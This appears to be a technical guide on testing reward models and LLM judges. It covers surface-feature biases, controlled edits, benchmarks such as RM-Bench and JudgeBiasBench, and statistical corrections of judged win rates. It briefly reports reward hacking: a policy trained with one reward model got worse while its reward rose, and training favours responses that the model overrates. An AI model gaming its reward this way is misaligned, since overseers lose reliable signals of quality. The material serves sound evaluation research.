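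The team should next compare how noisy the simulated and human labels are. It can have the simulator label each pair several times and check whether those labels agree with each other about 74% of the time, as the human annotators' labels do. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) separates two further questions: whether the model is more uncertain about the items that divide people, and whether its predicted vote share is close to the real one. A simulator can be more uncertain about the items that divide people and still underestimate disagreement on every item. Two human labels per pair are too few to estimate a vote share, so the team would need more labels on a subset of pairs.

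The next step should be to check where the simulator's errors fall. On the 200 pairs with two human labels, the annotators agreed on 148 and split on 52. Any simulator matches exactly one of the two labels on a split pair, so those pairs can't be used to measure its biases. If it matches a randomly chosen human label 70% of the time overall, it must be right on about 114 of the 148 agreed pairs and wrong on about 34.

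Those 34 errors are worth examining individually. Suppose people chose the shorter answer in 38% of pairs, as in AlpacaFarm. If the simulator's errors were unrelated to length, it would wrongly choose the longer answer in about 13 of the 34 cases. If it wrongly chose the longer answer in 25, it would have a length bias that the annotators don't share. The team should repeat the count for each assistant and each main type of prompt.

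If annotators also rate responses on separate criteria, such as accuracy and clarity, the team can compare how people and the simulator weigh them. *Learning What Evaluators Value* (2026) estimates two functions that predict overall scores from criterion scores, one for people and one for a language model, then measures the average squared difference between them. Plotting both functions while varying one criterion at a time shows where they differ, for example if the model penalizes a minor error more heavily than people do.

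Even a simulator with realistic errors can mislead the team about which method is best, so the last step is to check that conclusion. For each method it wants to compare, the team can train one reward model on the human labels for its 1,500 pairs and another on simulated labels for the same pairs. It can then test all of these models on the human-labelled pairs and see whether the same method performs best with both kinds of label.

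When only two methods are compared, simulated and human preferences will pick the same winner half of the time by luck, and 500 test pairs can detect only gaps of at least 5 to 6 points. The team should therefore include a comparison in which it expects a large gap. At 1.8 points per doubling, going from 200 training comparisons to 1,500 should add about 5 points. If the simulation shows a gain of 15 points, the team has no reason to trust it on smaller differences.

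The team needs to add realistic noise to the simulated labels before comparing their learning curve with the human one, because a gain of 2.6 points on noise-free labels corresponds to a gain of 1.8 points on human labels. It can then draw both curves from 100 to 1,500 comparisons. If the simulated curve stays within the human curve's intervals, the team can extend the simulation to 12,000 comparisons to see where the curve flattens. It has no human data at that size, so it should treat the result as a forecast and check it against the next batch of human labels before paying for the rest.

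## Checking whether scores follow quality or surface features

Two reward models that each rank 68% of the test pairs correctly can disagree on up to 64% of them, because each is wrong on 32% and their errors need not overlap. Test accuracy therefore doesn't show whether a model has learned to score answers by completeness, length or something else.

A small dataset makes this worse, because only the pairs on which two rules disagree can distinguish them. Suppose the longer answer is also the more complete one in 95% of the invented team's pairs. The two rules then disagree on only 75 of the 1,500 training comparisons, and some of those are mislabelled. With a random split, they disagree on only 25 of the 500 test pairs. If annotators care about completeness and label noise is equal across pairs, a model that learned only length would match about 17 fewer test labels than one that learned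 completeness. That difference of 3.5 percentage points is too small to detect with 500 pairs. If the longer answer were always the more complete one, even an enormous test set would not distinguish the rules.

In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) deliberately produced this failure with a simulated robot arm. Each scene held a large cube and a small one, and the arm was supposed to move the large one. In one task, a reward model learned from 500 comparisons of camera footage in which the large cube was always red. It correctly ranked every held-out pair with the same colours. When the researchers swapped the colours, its accuracy fell to 5.3%.

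### Baselines that ignore the content

The easiest check is to compare the reward model with a rule that always picks the longer response. In AlpacaFarm, people chose the longer response 62% of the time. If the same is true of the hypothetical team's pairs, the reward model's 68% is only six percentage points better than that rule.

Whether 500 pairs are enough to establish even those six points depends on how often the model and the rule disagree. If they disagree on 150 pairs, the model is right on 90 and the rule on 60, and a split at least as uneven as this would occur by chance about 2% of the time. If they disagree on 250, the split is 140 to 110, and that probability rises to about 7%.

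The team should look separately at the 190 pairs in which people chose the shorter answer, as with the pairs that favoured the old assistant. A reward model could match 264 of the 310 labels that favour the longer answer but only 76 of the 190 that favour the shorter one. Its overall accuracy would be 68%, but its accuracy on those 190 pairs would be 40%, which is worse than chance.

A smaller gap between the two groups is normal. If longer answers are usually better, a label that favours the shorter one is more likely to be a mistake. If labelling mistakes are equally common whichever answer is better, a model whose errors are unrelated to length would match about 72% of the labels that favour the longer answer and 62% of those that favour the shorter one.

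The baseline can also include features other than length, such as which assistant wrote the response. In the running example, always choosing the new assistant gives 67% accuracy, and the new assistant may also write longer answers. The team can fit a logistic regression to a few such features on the training pairs and use its held-out accuracy as the baseline. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, added response length, signs of a refusal, toxicity, and similarity to the prompt to text-based reward models trained on HH-RLHF. The area under the ROC curve, a ranking measure on which guessing scores 0.5, rose from below 0.74 to as much as 0.84. Simple features evidently help a good deal in predicting which response people chose.

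### Controlled pairs

A good baseline score suggests that the reward model may rely on length, but the answers in ordinary pairs also differ in other ways. To separate these differences, the team can edit answers from its test set to make controlled pairs, which differ in only one respect.

Style edits keep the content of an answer and change one surface feature: its length, formatting, tone, confidence, or agreement with the user. A reward model that judges content should give almost the same score after a style edit. Correctness edits keep the length, layout and tone but change what the answer claims, for example by altering a date, a dose or a line of code, and the score should fall as a result.

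The team knows what it changed, so the edits need no new preference labels. They should still be checked, preferably by a person, because a language model asked to lengthen an answer may add a new claim along with the padding.

To measure the effect of a style feature, the team starts with pairs that the reward model ranks correctly. The team adds the feature to the worse answer, removes it from the better one, and scores both again. The flip rate is the share of these pairs that the model then ranks incorrectly. With 100 pairs, a flip rate of 20% has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points.

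Some of the model's rankings will flip after any rewrite because the original scores were almost equal. To measure this, the team should paraphrase the same pairs without changing the feature and count the flips. It should also repeat the style edit on pairs that the model ranks wrongly and count how many it then ranks correctly. If the feature raises scores, most flips will favour the answer that gained it.

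For edits that introduce errors, the team can report how often the score falls. A reward model that cannot detect the errors would give the edited response a lower score about half the time.

### RM-Bench

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) is a public test that varies both the style and the correctness of responses to about 1,300 prompts on chat, code, mathematics and safety. For most prompts, GPT-4o wrote both the correct and the incorrect response, so a reward model cannot succeed by recognizing which response came from a stronger model. The exception is harmful requests, for which an uncensored model wrote the bad responses. For the chat prompts, the researchers got GPT-4o to insert factual errors into its own answers, and people confirmed that the errors were there.

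Each response comes in three styles: short, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings and lists. Pairing every version of the correct response with every version of the incorrect one gives nine comparisons per prompt. Normal accuracy covers the three pairs with matching styles. Easy accuracy covers the three in which the correct response has the more elaborate style, and hard accuracy covers the three in which the incorrect one does.

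A leading Skywork reward model of the time averaged 70.1% overall, but its hard accuracy was 46.6%, which is worse than guessing. One of Liu and colleagues' examples shows how this happens. A different reward model gave 4.48 to a correct sentence about Schrödinger's cat and 4.47 to the same sentence with "entanglement" in place of "superposition". Adding a clause about the paradoxes of quantum mechanics to the wrong sentence raised its score to 4.66, an increase of 0.19 points, compared with the 0.01 points lost for the error.

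Scores have risen since then. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports 87.1% for a generative reward model that gives reasons before its verdict. But an overall score includes the easy and normal pairs, so a team choosing a public reward model should look up its accuracy on the hard pairs.

### JudgeBiasBench

RM-Bench varies only length and formatting. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) introduced JudgeBiasBench, which covers twelve kinds of bias, in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*. Nine of these apply to models that score each response separately. For each kind, the researchers took 500 human-labelled pairs from the HelpSteer3 dataset. For style features, they used a language model to remove the feature from the preferred response and add it to the rejected one. The table shows the range of flip rates across seven public reward models.

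| Feature added to the worse response | Correct verdicts that flipped |
|---|---|
| Attractive formatting | 20.4–50.2% |
| Extra length | 12.5–38.2% |
| Specific-sounding details | 7.8–38.2% |
| Confident wording | 6.3–28.1% |
| Agreement with the user or flattery | 10.5–20.5% |
| Positive emotional tone | 4.7–14.9% |
| Citations and appeals to authority | 3.5–12.4% |

Reward models with the same ordinary accuracy can still show these differences. Two of the models, both built on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, each ranked 83% of the original pairs correctly. After the edits, one of them, a Skywork-Reward-V2 model, still ranked 81.5% correctly, while the other fell to 68.9%. Zhou and colleagues attribute the robustness of the Skywork-Reward-V2 models to larger and better-filtered preference data.

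Flip rates alone would make the Skywork model look more biased than it is. After the edits, it wrongly ranked 288 pairs it had originally ranked correctly, a flip rate of over 11%, but it also correctly ranked 243 of the 510 pairs it had originally ranked wrongly. Edits designed to make a pair harder should not correct nearly half of a model's mistakes. Either the responses in those pairs had similar scores to begin with, or the rewriting changed more than the intended feature.

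The researchers also added statements of identity to the start of the better response, such as a sentence saying that the speaker is a woman or is Black. These statements flipped between 15% and 55% of correct verdicts. Zhou and colleagues interpret this as evidence of discriminatory associations. But such a sentence is also irrelevant and, from an AI assistant, false, so a model might lower the score for either reason. Comparing statements about different groups would test prejudice better.

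Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, checked whether the originally preferred response was still better after the rewriting. It rejected 203 of the 500 pairs in which the only change was a sentence about race. Such a sentence rarely changes which response is better, so Gemini's judgements probably differed from many of the original human labels. In the remaining pairs, Gemini's judgements match the annotators', and the better response may be easier to identify than average.

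Zhou and colleagues also trained their own reward models. With an ordinary pairwise loss, a model based on Llama 3.1 ranked 79.8% of the original pairs correctly and 60.0% of the edited ones. They also tried adding training examples in which a flawed response had an attractive surface feature, and using a loss that compares the good response with several bad ones at once. Together, these changes raised accuracy on edited pairs to 83.7% but lowered it slightly on the original pairs, to 77.2%.

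So the trained model did better on the pairs that should have been harder. In both the added training examples and the style edits, the attractive feature was always on the worse response, so the model may have learned to penalize confidence or formatting. A team that trains on edited pairs should put each feature on the better response about half the time, in both the training and test sets.

### Whether more comparisons solve the problem

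If a model relies on the wrong feature, the obvious remedy is to collect more data. Hwang and colleagues tested this remedy on two of their robot tasks, picking up and placing the larger cube, with 200 to 2,000 comparisons per task. In these experiments, the models received numerical descriptions of the scene instead of images.

The researchers compared ordinary Bradley–Terry training with two methods that also used the stated reason for each choice, which was "the cube is larger". One added the reason as an extra training target. The other, ReCouPLe, turns the reason into a vector and splits the model's representation of each robot movement into a part along this vector and a remainder. Training then forces the difference in scores to come from the part along the vector. The table shows accuracy after the researchers swapped the colours.

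| Method | Picking, 200 | Picking, 2,000 | Placing, 200 | Placing, 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 57.3% | 69.3% | 66.7% | 76.7% |
| Reason as extra target | 54.0% | 76.0% | 73.3% | 76.0% |
| ReCouPLe, stricter version | 73.3% | 91.3% | 74.7% | 92.0% |

The first two methods improved more than Hwang and colleagues suggest when they call the improvement marginal. Bradley–Terry training gained 12 points on picking and 10 on placing, and the method with the extra target gained 22 on picking but only 3 on placing. Still, even with ten times as much data, both methods only roughly matched ReCouPLe's accuracy with 200 comparisons.

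More varied data helped even without reasons. In the image experiments, the model that had scored 5.3% after the colour swap scored 58.7% when the researchers trained it on four tasks together, two with a large red cube and two with a large blue one. This suggests that the invented team should look for prompts where a short or plain answer is better, instead of buying another random batch.

Asking annotators for reasons may also be worthwhile, even if they give them for only some comparisons. With reasons on a quarter of the comparisons, ReCouPLe scored 78.3% on picking after the colour swap, compared with 54.0% for a Bradley–Terry model trained on that task alone. However, a program supplied all the labels and reasons in these experiments, and size was always the correct explanation. People's reasons for preferring one written answer over another are more varied and sometimes wrong.

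### Values inherited from the base model

The base model can determine how a reward model scores a response when the preference comparisons do not. Christian found that reward models based on Llama favour words about agency, while those based on Gemma favour words about communion. The test needed no preference labels. Each reward model scored every token in its vocabulary as a one-word answer to questions such as what the greatest thing ever is. Of two reward models from the same developer, the one based on Llama gave its highest scores to variations of "Freedom", and the one based on Gemma to variations of "Love".

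The differences were medium-sized (Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43). On average, five of the ten highest-scoring tokens in the Gemma-based models were about communion and none were about agency, while in the Llama-based models 3.67 were about communion and 2.33 about agency. The base models' probabilities for these words showed the same pattern before any reward training.

To test whether enough preference data would remove the difference, Christian trained new reward models on both families with identical settings, varying the source and amount of data. The paper calls the difference "surprisingly durable". One of the datasets contained about 77,000 comparisons, roughly fifty times as many as the invented team's training set. The team therefore has little reason to expect 1,500 labels to override what its reward model inherits from the base model.

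The team can check for this by training a second reward model from another base family on the same 1,500 comparisons. If both models agree with human judgements about 68% of the time but rank responses to new kinds of prompt differently, the labels have not determined those rankings. This test should use full responses, since a model's preference between single words may have little effect on how it scores a paragraph about something else.

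### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

An ordinary reward model produces only a number, so a team has to infer its reasons from edits. A generative reward model writes out its reasons, which the team can compare with a reference. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) starts with two generative reward models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, which had almost the same label accuracy on HelpSteer3 (74.1% and 74.7%). The same policy kept improving when trained with Qwen3-14B but got much worse when trained with RRM-32B, even as its reward rose.

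To test the reward model's reasons for its choices, the evaluation used reference explanations that Gemini 3 Pro wrote for each test pair. On HelpSteer3, Gemini combined the comments of several annotators. On two other benchmarks, it received only the correct label and had to explain it. Gemini then checked whether the reward model's explanation identified the deciding factors in the reference. An explanation that a response was better for its bullet points would fail if the reference gave empathy as the reason.

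Lai and colleagues call a correct verdict with a failed explanation spurious. On HelpSteer3, 40.0% of Qwen3-14B's correct verdicts were spurious, compared with 59.0% of RRM-32B's. The combined score is the share of all pairs on which both the verdict and the explanation are right:

combined score = label accuracy × (1 − spurious share).

This gives 44.5% for Qwen3-14B and 30.6% for RRM-32B. Across reward models, the combined score on HelpSteer3 had a correlation of 0.947 with the average performance of the policies trained with them, compared with 0.366 for label accuracy.

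This analysis appears from its description to have covered only seven reward models. With seven points, the 95% interval around a correlation of 0.366 runs from about −0.5 to 0.9, and the interval around 0.947 runs from about 0.7 to 0.99. Most of the contrast between the two correlations also comes from one model, RRM-32B, whose policy collapsed. Among the other six, which have published policy results, label accuracy correlates with policy performance at 0.81 and the combined score at 0.90.

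Lai and colleagues provide better support with a more controlled comparison. They trained two versions of an 8-billion-parameter reward model on the same data. One earned a reward for every correct verdict, and the other only if its explanation also passed. Their label accuracies on HelpSteer3 were almost equal, at 72.9% and 73.1%, but their combined scores were 40.4% and 47.8%. The policies trained with them averaged 57.6 and 59.7 points across eight benchmarks. The 14-billion-parameter versions showed a similar gap of 2.3 points.

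Another limitation is that Gemini both wrote the reference explanations and judged the models' explanations against them. Its own explanations passed more often than any other model's, perhaps partly because they resembled its references. People checked only 53 of its judgements, but agreed with most of them. A valid explanation may also fail because it differs from the reference, since a response can be better for several reasons.

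Wang and colleagues avoided some of these problems by starting from people's own reasons. They used GPT-5 to split annotators' comments on HelpSteer3 into separate points, then measured how many of those points 19 language models each recovered. Two OpenAI models, o3 and o3-mini, had similar label accuracy, but o3-mini's share of recovered points was almost 50% lower. In one example, a user wanted advertisements of at most 100 characters. o3 found that one response broke the limit, while o3-mini praised the other response for its emoji and for a heading that mentioned the limit.

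Even the best models recovered only about 40% of the points human annotators made. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many of one annotator's points a second annotator would mention. A written explanation also may not describe what produced the verdict. Controlled edits avoid this problem because the evaluator changes the response and measures how the score changes.

### When surface features are part of quality

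These tests mostly treat style as a distraction, which can be unfair to a reward model. Readers may follow instructions more easily in a numbered list than in a dense paragraph, and a longer answer may be better because it explains more. In *RIGHTDIFF*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) apply a strict rule when preparing training data for a generative reward model. They count a difference as material if it affects factual correctness, reasoning or an explicit requirement, and they count length and formatting as immaterial unless the prompt asks for them. This rule is easy to apply but leaves out readability. Lai and colleagues' more lenient instructions for label-based references allowed Gemini to cite formatting as the deciding factor when two responses had similar content.

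The team can measure how much formatting matters to its annotators by showing them the same content as a list and as a paragraph. If 60% choose the list, the Bradley–Terry formula implies a score difference of log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4. A reward model that scores lists 0.4 points higher matches the annotators' preference, but a difference of 2 points exaggerates it, because it predicts that 88% would choose the list.

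Even a formatting preference of the right size can outweigh the penalty for errors. If a list adds 0.4 points and a factual error subtracts 0.3, the reward model will rank a wrong answer in a list above a correct one in a paragraph. The team should decide before testing what it will accept, for instance that formatting may affect the ranking of two correct answers but must never make a wrong answer score higher than a right one. The team also needs a separate rule for responses that agree with a mistaken user, because annotators may reward those too.

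## Deciding whether scores can stand in for human raters

If the reward model passes the checks for surface features, the hypothetical team can use it to measure response quality without training any assistant on its scores. The model can score far more responses than the annotators have time to compare. The team might want it to replace an annotator on individual pairs, or only to estimate an average, such as how often people prefer the new assistant. A model can be good enough for one use but not the other.

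### Replacing an annotator's verdict

Two annotators agree on only 74% of pairs, so a person would not match the team's labels perfectly either. To allow for such disagreement, Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed comparing an LLM judge with individual people. Their test needs at least three annotators and 50 to 100 items.

The researchers leave out one annotator and measure, for each item, how well the LLM and that annotator each match the others. Suppose annotators 1 and 2 chose response A and annotator 3 chose B. If the LLM chose A, it does better than annotator 3, who matches neither of the others. It ties with annotator 1, because both match annotator 2 and neither matches annotator 3. A tie counts in favour of both.

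This gives two shares: how often the LLM did at least as well as the annotator, and how often the annotator did at least as well as the LLM. A t-test checks whether the first share is larger than the second minus an allowance, which reflects the higher cost of human labels. The usual allowance is 0.10 for crowd workers, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.20 for experts. The researchers repeat the test for every annotator and correct for the number of tests. The LLM passes overall if it passes the test against at least half of the annotators. Calderon and colleagues tried six LLMs on ten datasets, and at least one LLM passed on nine of the datasets with some form of prompting.

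Because this procedure compares the LLM with particular people, researchers must know who gave each label and have enough labels from each person. In preference data, many people often label a few pairs each. *AltRA-Test* removes the requirement by pooling the annotators:

1. Draw items at random with replacement until the sample is as large as the original set.
2. For each item drawn, pick three of its human labels at random. Every item needs at least three.
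3. Make a second panel by replacing one of the three labels with the LLM's.
4. Compute Krippendorff's alpha for each set of panels. Alpha is 1 minus the observed disagreement divided by the disagreement expected by chance, so 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means chance level.
5. Subtract the human panels' alpha from the mixed panels' alpha, then add 0.1 × (1 − human alpha). This allowance lets disagreement rise by up to 10%.

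The researchers repeat these steps several hundred times, and the LLM passes if at least 95% of the results are above zero.

The hypothetical team cannot run the test yet, because its 200 repeated pairs have only two labels each. Adding a third label to each would take 200 more judgements, which the team could also use to study label noise. But it can already estimate the outcome. Any two annotators disagree 26% of the time. If the reward model replaces one of three annotators, two of the three comparisons between annotators involve the model, which disagrees with people 32% of the time. Average disagreement rises from 26% to (26 + 32 + 32)/3 = 30%, a relative increase of about 15%, so the model would probably fail.

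The model would need an accuracy of just over 70% to stay within the 10% allowance. This assumes that the team randomises the order of the two responses and records labels by position, so that chance disagreement stays at 50%. An LLM judge with 71% accuracy would be within the allowance, but so narrowly that the team would probably need thousands of pairs to confirm it.

### What a pass shows

About 100 items are often enough when the LLM is clearly better than a typical annotator. In the simulations in *AltRA-Test*, the test accepted 88% of simulated LLMs that made fewer errors than the simulated people when it used 100 items, and 98% when it used 200. It accepted fewer than 5% of those that made more errors. These simulations used four possible labels. Tasks with only two labels require more items, so a team that collects choices between two responses would need more than 100.

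On real data, 18 LLM judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations of judge and dataset when they reasoned before answering. They passed in 95 when a pass with any of up to five prompting methods counted. This second criterion is somewhat lenient because it gave each judge several chances on the same items.

All of these judges were LLMs, so the pass rates don't show how often a reward model would pass. A reward model trained on 1,500 labels from the same annotators may have learned some of their habits, which would help it pass, but it may also be a much weaker judge than an LLM.

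One dataset consists of photographs with known answers that many people have labelled, and the average person is right 94% of the time. Nine combinations of judge and prompt were at least that accurate, and eight of them passed. None of the 36 less accurate combinations did.

The test is informative only if people agree with each other to some extent. The allowance grows with human disagreement, so almost any judge can pass when people hardly agree. In the simulations, an LLM that chose labels at random began to pass once human alpha fell below 0.1. *AltRA-Test* therefore recommends a minimum alpha of 0.2. Its datasets of preferences between generated images, speech clips and videos were all below this level, while MultiPref's preferences between text responses reached 0.28. The invented team's agreement rate of 74% corresponds to an alpha of 0.48, which is above the minimum.

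A model can also pass without reflecting the views of a minority of annotators, because the test compares it with the whole pool. In one simulation, the annotators formed a larger and a smaller group with different views. An LLM that followed only the larger group usually passed, but one that followed the smaller group rarely did if the larger group dominated the pool.

The researchers looked for the same problem in DICES-350, a dataset in which 123 people rated the safety of conversations. Four judges passed the test on the full pool of raters. When the researchers repeated the test within 13 groups defined by age, education, gender and race, only one judge passed in every group. The other three failed among Latinx raters, and one of them also failed in two other groups.

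*AltRA-Test* interprets the failures as misalignment that pooling had hidden. The evidence does not firmly support this interpretation, because the judges missed the threshold only slightly, and failing this kind of test means that the data did not establish adequate agreement, not that agreement was poor. A good judge is also more likely to fail at least one test when there are 13. Still, a team whose users include distinct groups should run the test within each group, which requires three labels per pair from members of that group.

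Even if the model clearly passes, the result only supports replacing one label in three. If the team replaces all its annotators, no human labels will be left to offset the model's errors, and any consistent bias towards one assistant will distort every average.

### Correcting a win rate

Suppose both of the team's assistants answer 20,000 new prompts and nobody labels the responses. The reward model scores the new assistant's answer higher in 58.7% of the pairs. With so many pairs, the 95% interval is only ±0.7 percentage points. But people chose the new assistant in two thirds of the 500 test pairs, so the rate at which they would choose it on the new prompts probably falls outside that interval.

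The team can use its test labels to correct for this. Of the roughly 333 pairs in which people chose the new assistant, the model did too in 233, or 70%. Of the other 167, it chose the old assistant in 107, or 64%, and wrongly chose the new one in the remaining 36%. If people prefer the new assistant in a share w of all pairs, the model should choose it in a share

0.70w + 0.36(1 − w).

Setting this equal to 0.587 and solving for w gives

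w = (0.587 + 0.64 − 1) / (0.70 + 0.64 − 1) = 0.227 / 0.34 ≈ 67%.

Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen correction. It removes the eight-point bias, but the result is very uncertain. The team estimated the 70% and 64% from its test pairs, and dividing by 0.34 almost triples any error in the numerator, so the 95% interval is about ±12 points. The human labels alone give 66.7% ± 4.1, so the corrected estimate is less precise even though it uses more data.

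The correction ignores something the team already knows, which is how often people preferred the new assistant in the labelled pairs. Prediction-powered inference, a method from 2023, uses that information. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, describe the basic version as

estimate = (model's win rate on unlabelled pairs) + (human win rate − model's win rate on labelled pairs).

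In the running example, this is 58.7% + (66.7% − 58.7%) = 66.7%. The term in brackets measures the model's bias, and adding it makes the estimate unbiased even if the model is poor. But the team must estimate the bias from only 500 pairs, and if the model often disagrees with people, that estimate is noisier than the human win rate.

A tuned version avoids this problem by giving less weight to the model:

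estimate = (human win rate) + λ × (model's win rate on unlabelled pairs − model's win rate on labelled pairs).

Setting λ to 1 gives the basic version, and setting it to 0 ignores the model. The best value depends on how strongly the two sets of verdicts vary together:

λ = Cov(human, model) / [(1 + n/N) × Var(model)],

where n is the number of labelled pairs and N the number of unlabelled ones. For the invented team, λ is about 0.30. The table compares the methods, with the last column giving the number of human labels that would produce the same interval on their own.

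| Method | Estimated win rate | 95% interval | Equivalent human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone, 20,000 pairs | 58.7% | ± 0.7 points, but biased | n/a |
| Human labels alone, 500 pairs | 66.7% | ± 4.1 points | 500 |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | 67% | ± 12.2 points | 58 |
| Prediction-powered, basic | 66.7% | ± 5.0 points | 350 |
| Prediction-powered, tuned | 66.7% | ± 3.9 points | 560 |

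At this accuracy, 20,000 model verdicts are worth about 60 human labels. The team should use the verdicts if scoring is almost free, but it can't cut its labelling budget by much.

### Why a judge rarely doubles the value of human labels

More unlabelled pairs would not help much. Dorner and colleagues prove that, however many judge verdicts are available, the number of human labels is effectively multiplied by at most

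1 / (1 − ρ²),

where ρ is the correlation between the human and judge verdicts. If b is the human win rate, m is the model's, and p and q are the shares of pairs it gets right when people choose the new and the old assistant, then

ρ² = b(1 − b)(p + q − 1)² / [m(1 − m)].

For the running example, ρ² is 0.222 × 0.34² / (0.587 × 0.413), or 0.106. The multiplier is 1.12, which gives the figure of 560. No other unbiased method can do better if the verdicts are binary, the labelled and unlabelled cases are random draws from the same population, and the method uses only the verdicts, not the content of the responses.

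Their main theorem covers judges that are no better than the system they evaluate. If the judge's verdict matches the human one in at least half of cases, and this agreement rate is no higher than the evaluated system's true score (such as its accuracy or win rate), then ρ² is at most one half, so the judge can at most double the value of the human labels.

Suppose a system answers correctly 90% of the time and a judge's verdicts are also right 90% of the time. In the best case, the judge catches all of the system's errors, which are 10% of the answers. The judge's own errors are then false alarms on another 10%, so half of the answers it flags are correct. The squared correlation (ρ²) between the judge's verdicts and the human labels is 0.44 in this case. With that correlation, 500 human labels combined with the judge's verdicts on many more answers estimate the system's accuracy about as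 precisely as 900 human labels alone.

The hypothetical team just misses the theorem's condition because the model's agreement (68%) is higher than the new assistant's win rate (66.7%). This makes no practical difference, since the exact formula already limits the gain to 12%. Win rate is also a poor indicator of an assistant's capability, so comparing b with the agreement is more informative for tasks with correct answers.

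Label noise also limits the gain. Even a perfect reward model would match at most 84.6% of the team's labels, the upper end of the range for the accuracy ceiling. At that accuracy, ρ² would be 0.41, so 500 labels combined with the model's scores would give an estimate no more precise than about 850 labels alone.

When Dorner and colleagues tested judges on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and on MT-Bench, the gains were often much smaller than a factor of two. The gains exceeded a factor of two only when leading models of 2024 judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B on MMLU. The theorem allows this because such a judge is better than the system it evaluates. A strong current model that judges a small assistant might also reduce the number of labels needed by more than half, and so might any judge on a task where checking an answer is much easier than producing it.

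The team can gain a little more from its reward model by using the predicted probability for each pair instead of a yes-or-no verdict. If two responses scored 1.3 and 0.5, the first would then count as 0.69 of a win. On MMLU, probabilities consistently gave larger gains than verdicts, though the gain stayed below a factor of two for the strongest models. Dorner and colleagues also prove a limit of two for prediction-powered inference in this case, under a similar condition on the recalibrated probabilities.

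### Why the agreement rate is not enough

Many studies justify an LLM judge by its agreement with people, but agreement only loosely limits how biased an average can be. A judge that agrees with people on a share r of cases can overstate or understate a win rate by as much as 1 − r. At 68% agreement, the invented team's model could have given the new assistant a win rate anywhere from 34.7% to 98.7%, depending on the direction of its errors.

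High agreement doesn't guarantee that a model's verdicts are informative. Suppose people prefer the new assistant in 80% of pairs, and a model picks the new assistant at random 80% of the time, regardless of the answers. The model will agree with people on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of pairs, and the model's estimate of the new assistant's win rate will be unbiased. But its verdicts are unrelated to the human ones, so they can't reduce the number of human labels the team needs.

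The bias often differs between assistants, so it can change their ranking as well as their scores. Dorner and colleagues give an extreme example with two-way classification, in which several models are correct on every question that the judge gets right, and also on some that it gets wrong. Each additional correct answer counts as an error because it differs from the judge's, so the better a model is, the lower it ranks. In a realistic case, Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters was 79% accurate on MMLU, yet using its answers as the key badly scrambled the ranking of the ten best models.

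### Methods that estimate the judge's errors

Two papers from 2026 propose better ways to use the judge's separate error rates. In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) designed a test for certifying that a system's failure rate is below a chosen limit. They estimate the judge's error rates on a small human-labelled set, then calculate the failure rate the judge would find if the system were exactly at the limit. To pass, the system's judged failure rate must be below that figure by a margin that allows for uncertainty in the error rates. This keeps the chance of certifying a system that fails too often below a set level, such as 5%.

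The team could use this test to show that people prefer the new assistant more than half of the time. If people were evenly split, the reward model would choose the new assistant in 0.5 × 0.70 + 0.5 × 0.36 = 53% of pairs. Allowing for uncertainty at the 5% level raises the threshold to 56.7%. The reward model chose the new assistant in 58.7% of pairs, so the new assistant passes.

But the 500 human labels alone are much stronger evidence for the same conclusion, with a result 7.5 standard errors above an even split, compared with 2.5 for the model-based test. Even with unlimited model verdicts, a Rogan–Gladen estimate beats the human labels alone only if ρ² is above one half. According to Dorner and colleagues' theorem, ρ² can't be that high when the judge's agreement is no higher than the evaluated system's score.

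Most of the loss comes from having to estimate the error rates. If the team knew the 70% and 64% exactly, the interval around its corrected win rate would shrink from ±12 points to ±2. Feng and colleagues call this loss the oracle gap and found it in all the practical methods they tried. They acknowledge that versions of prediction-powered inference had more statistical power than their test, but they think estimating error rates has the advantage of showing what kind of mistakes a judge makes, which helps a team choose between judges.

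Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, estimate the failure rate and the judge's two error rates together by maximum likelihood. They use the human labels both to measure the judge's errors and as direct evidence about the failure rate. They also restrict each error rate to a range based on the labelled data, by default a 75% credible interval. In the running example, this would keep the model's 70% between about 67% and 73%. With 50 labels, the range would be much wider.

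The restriction can introduce some bias, since the true rate may lie outside the range, but it keeps the estimate from drifting to implausible values when labels are scarce. The theorem about doubling covers only unbiased methods, so it does not apply here. The reported gains are still modest. The method's mean squared error was up to about 9% lower than that of comparable methods. A version that groups cases by the judge's confidence reduced the error by up to about 30% compared with the strongest baseline, with the largest gains when labels were fewest. Collecting about 43% more labels would achieve the same 30% reduction.

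Some developers instead correct a judge for a known bias, such as a preference for long answers, without using human labels to measure its overall error. This can make the results worse. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) reports a test on Nectar, a dataset with seven responses to each prompt, in which the judge had to find the best two. Correcting for length lowered the share it found from 0.58 to 0.52. GPT-4 had supplied the reference rankings and favoured detailed responses, so length helped predict the rankings. Correcting for length also made the results worse on a collection of summaries rated by people, where length correlated at 0.79 with the human scores. The correction helped on a test where the human labels did not favour longer answers.

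### When the correction fails

All of these methods assume that the model makes the same kinds of error on the unlabelled pairs as on the labelled ones. A new policy can break this assumption. Suppose the team replaces its new assistant with a third one that writes in a style the reward model scores highly. People prefer the third assistant to the old one in half of the pairs. The reward model scores it higher in 78% of the pairs where people prefer it and in 46% of the pairs where they don't, so the third assistant's win rate based on reward model scores is 62%.

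If the team applies the error rates from its original test, the Rogan–Gladen correction gives (0.62 + 0.64 − 1)/0.34, or 76%. Tuned prediction-powered inference with the old labels gives 68%. Both are further from the true 50% than the uncorrected figure. Dorner and colleagues stress that a judge's bias can vary greatly between models, so a team has to estimate it again for each one. Re-estimating the bias matters most for a policy trained against the reward model, because training can favour responses that the reward model overrates.

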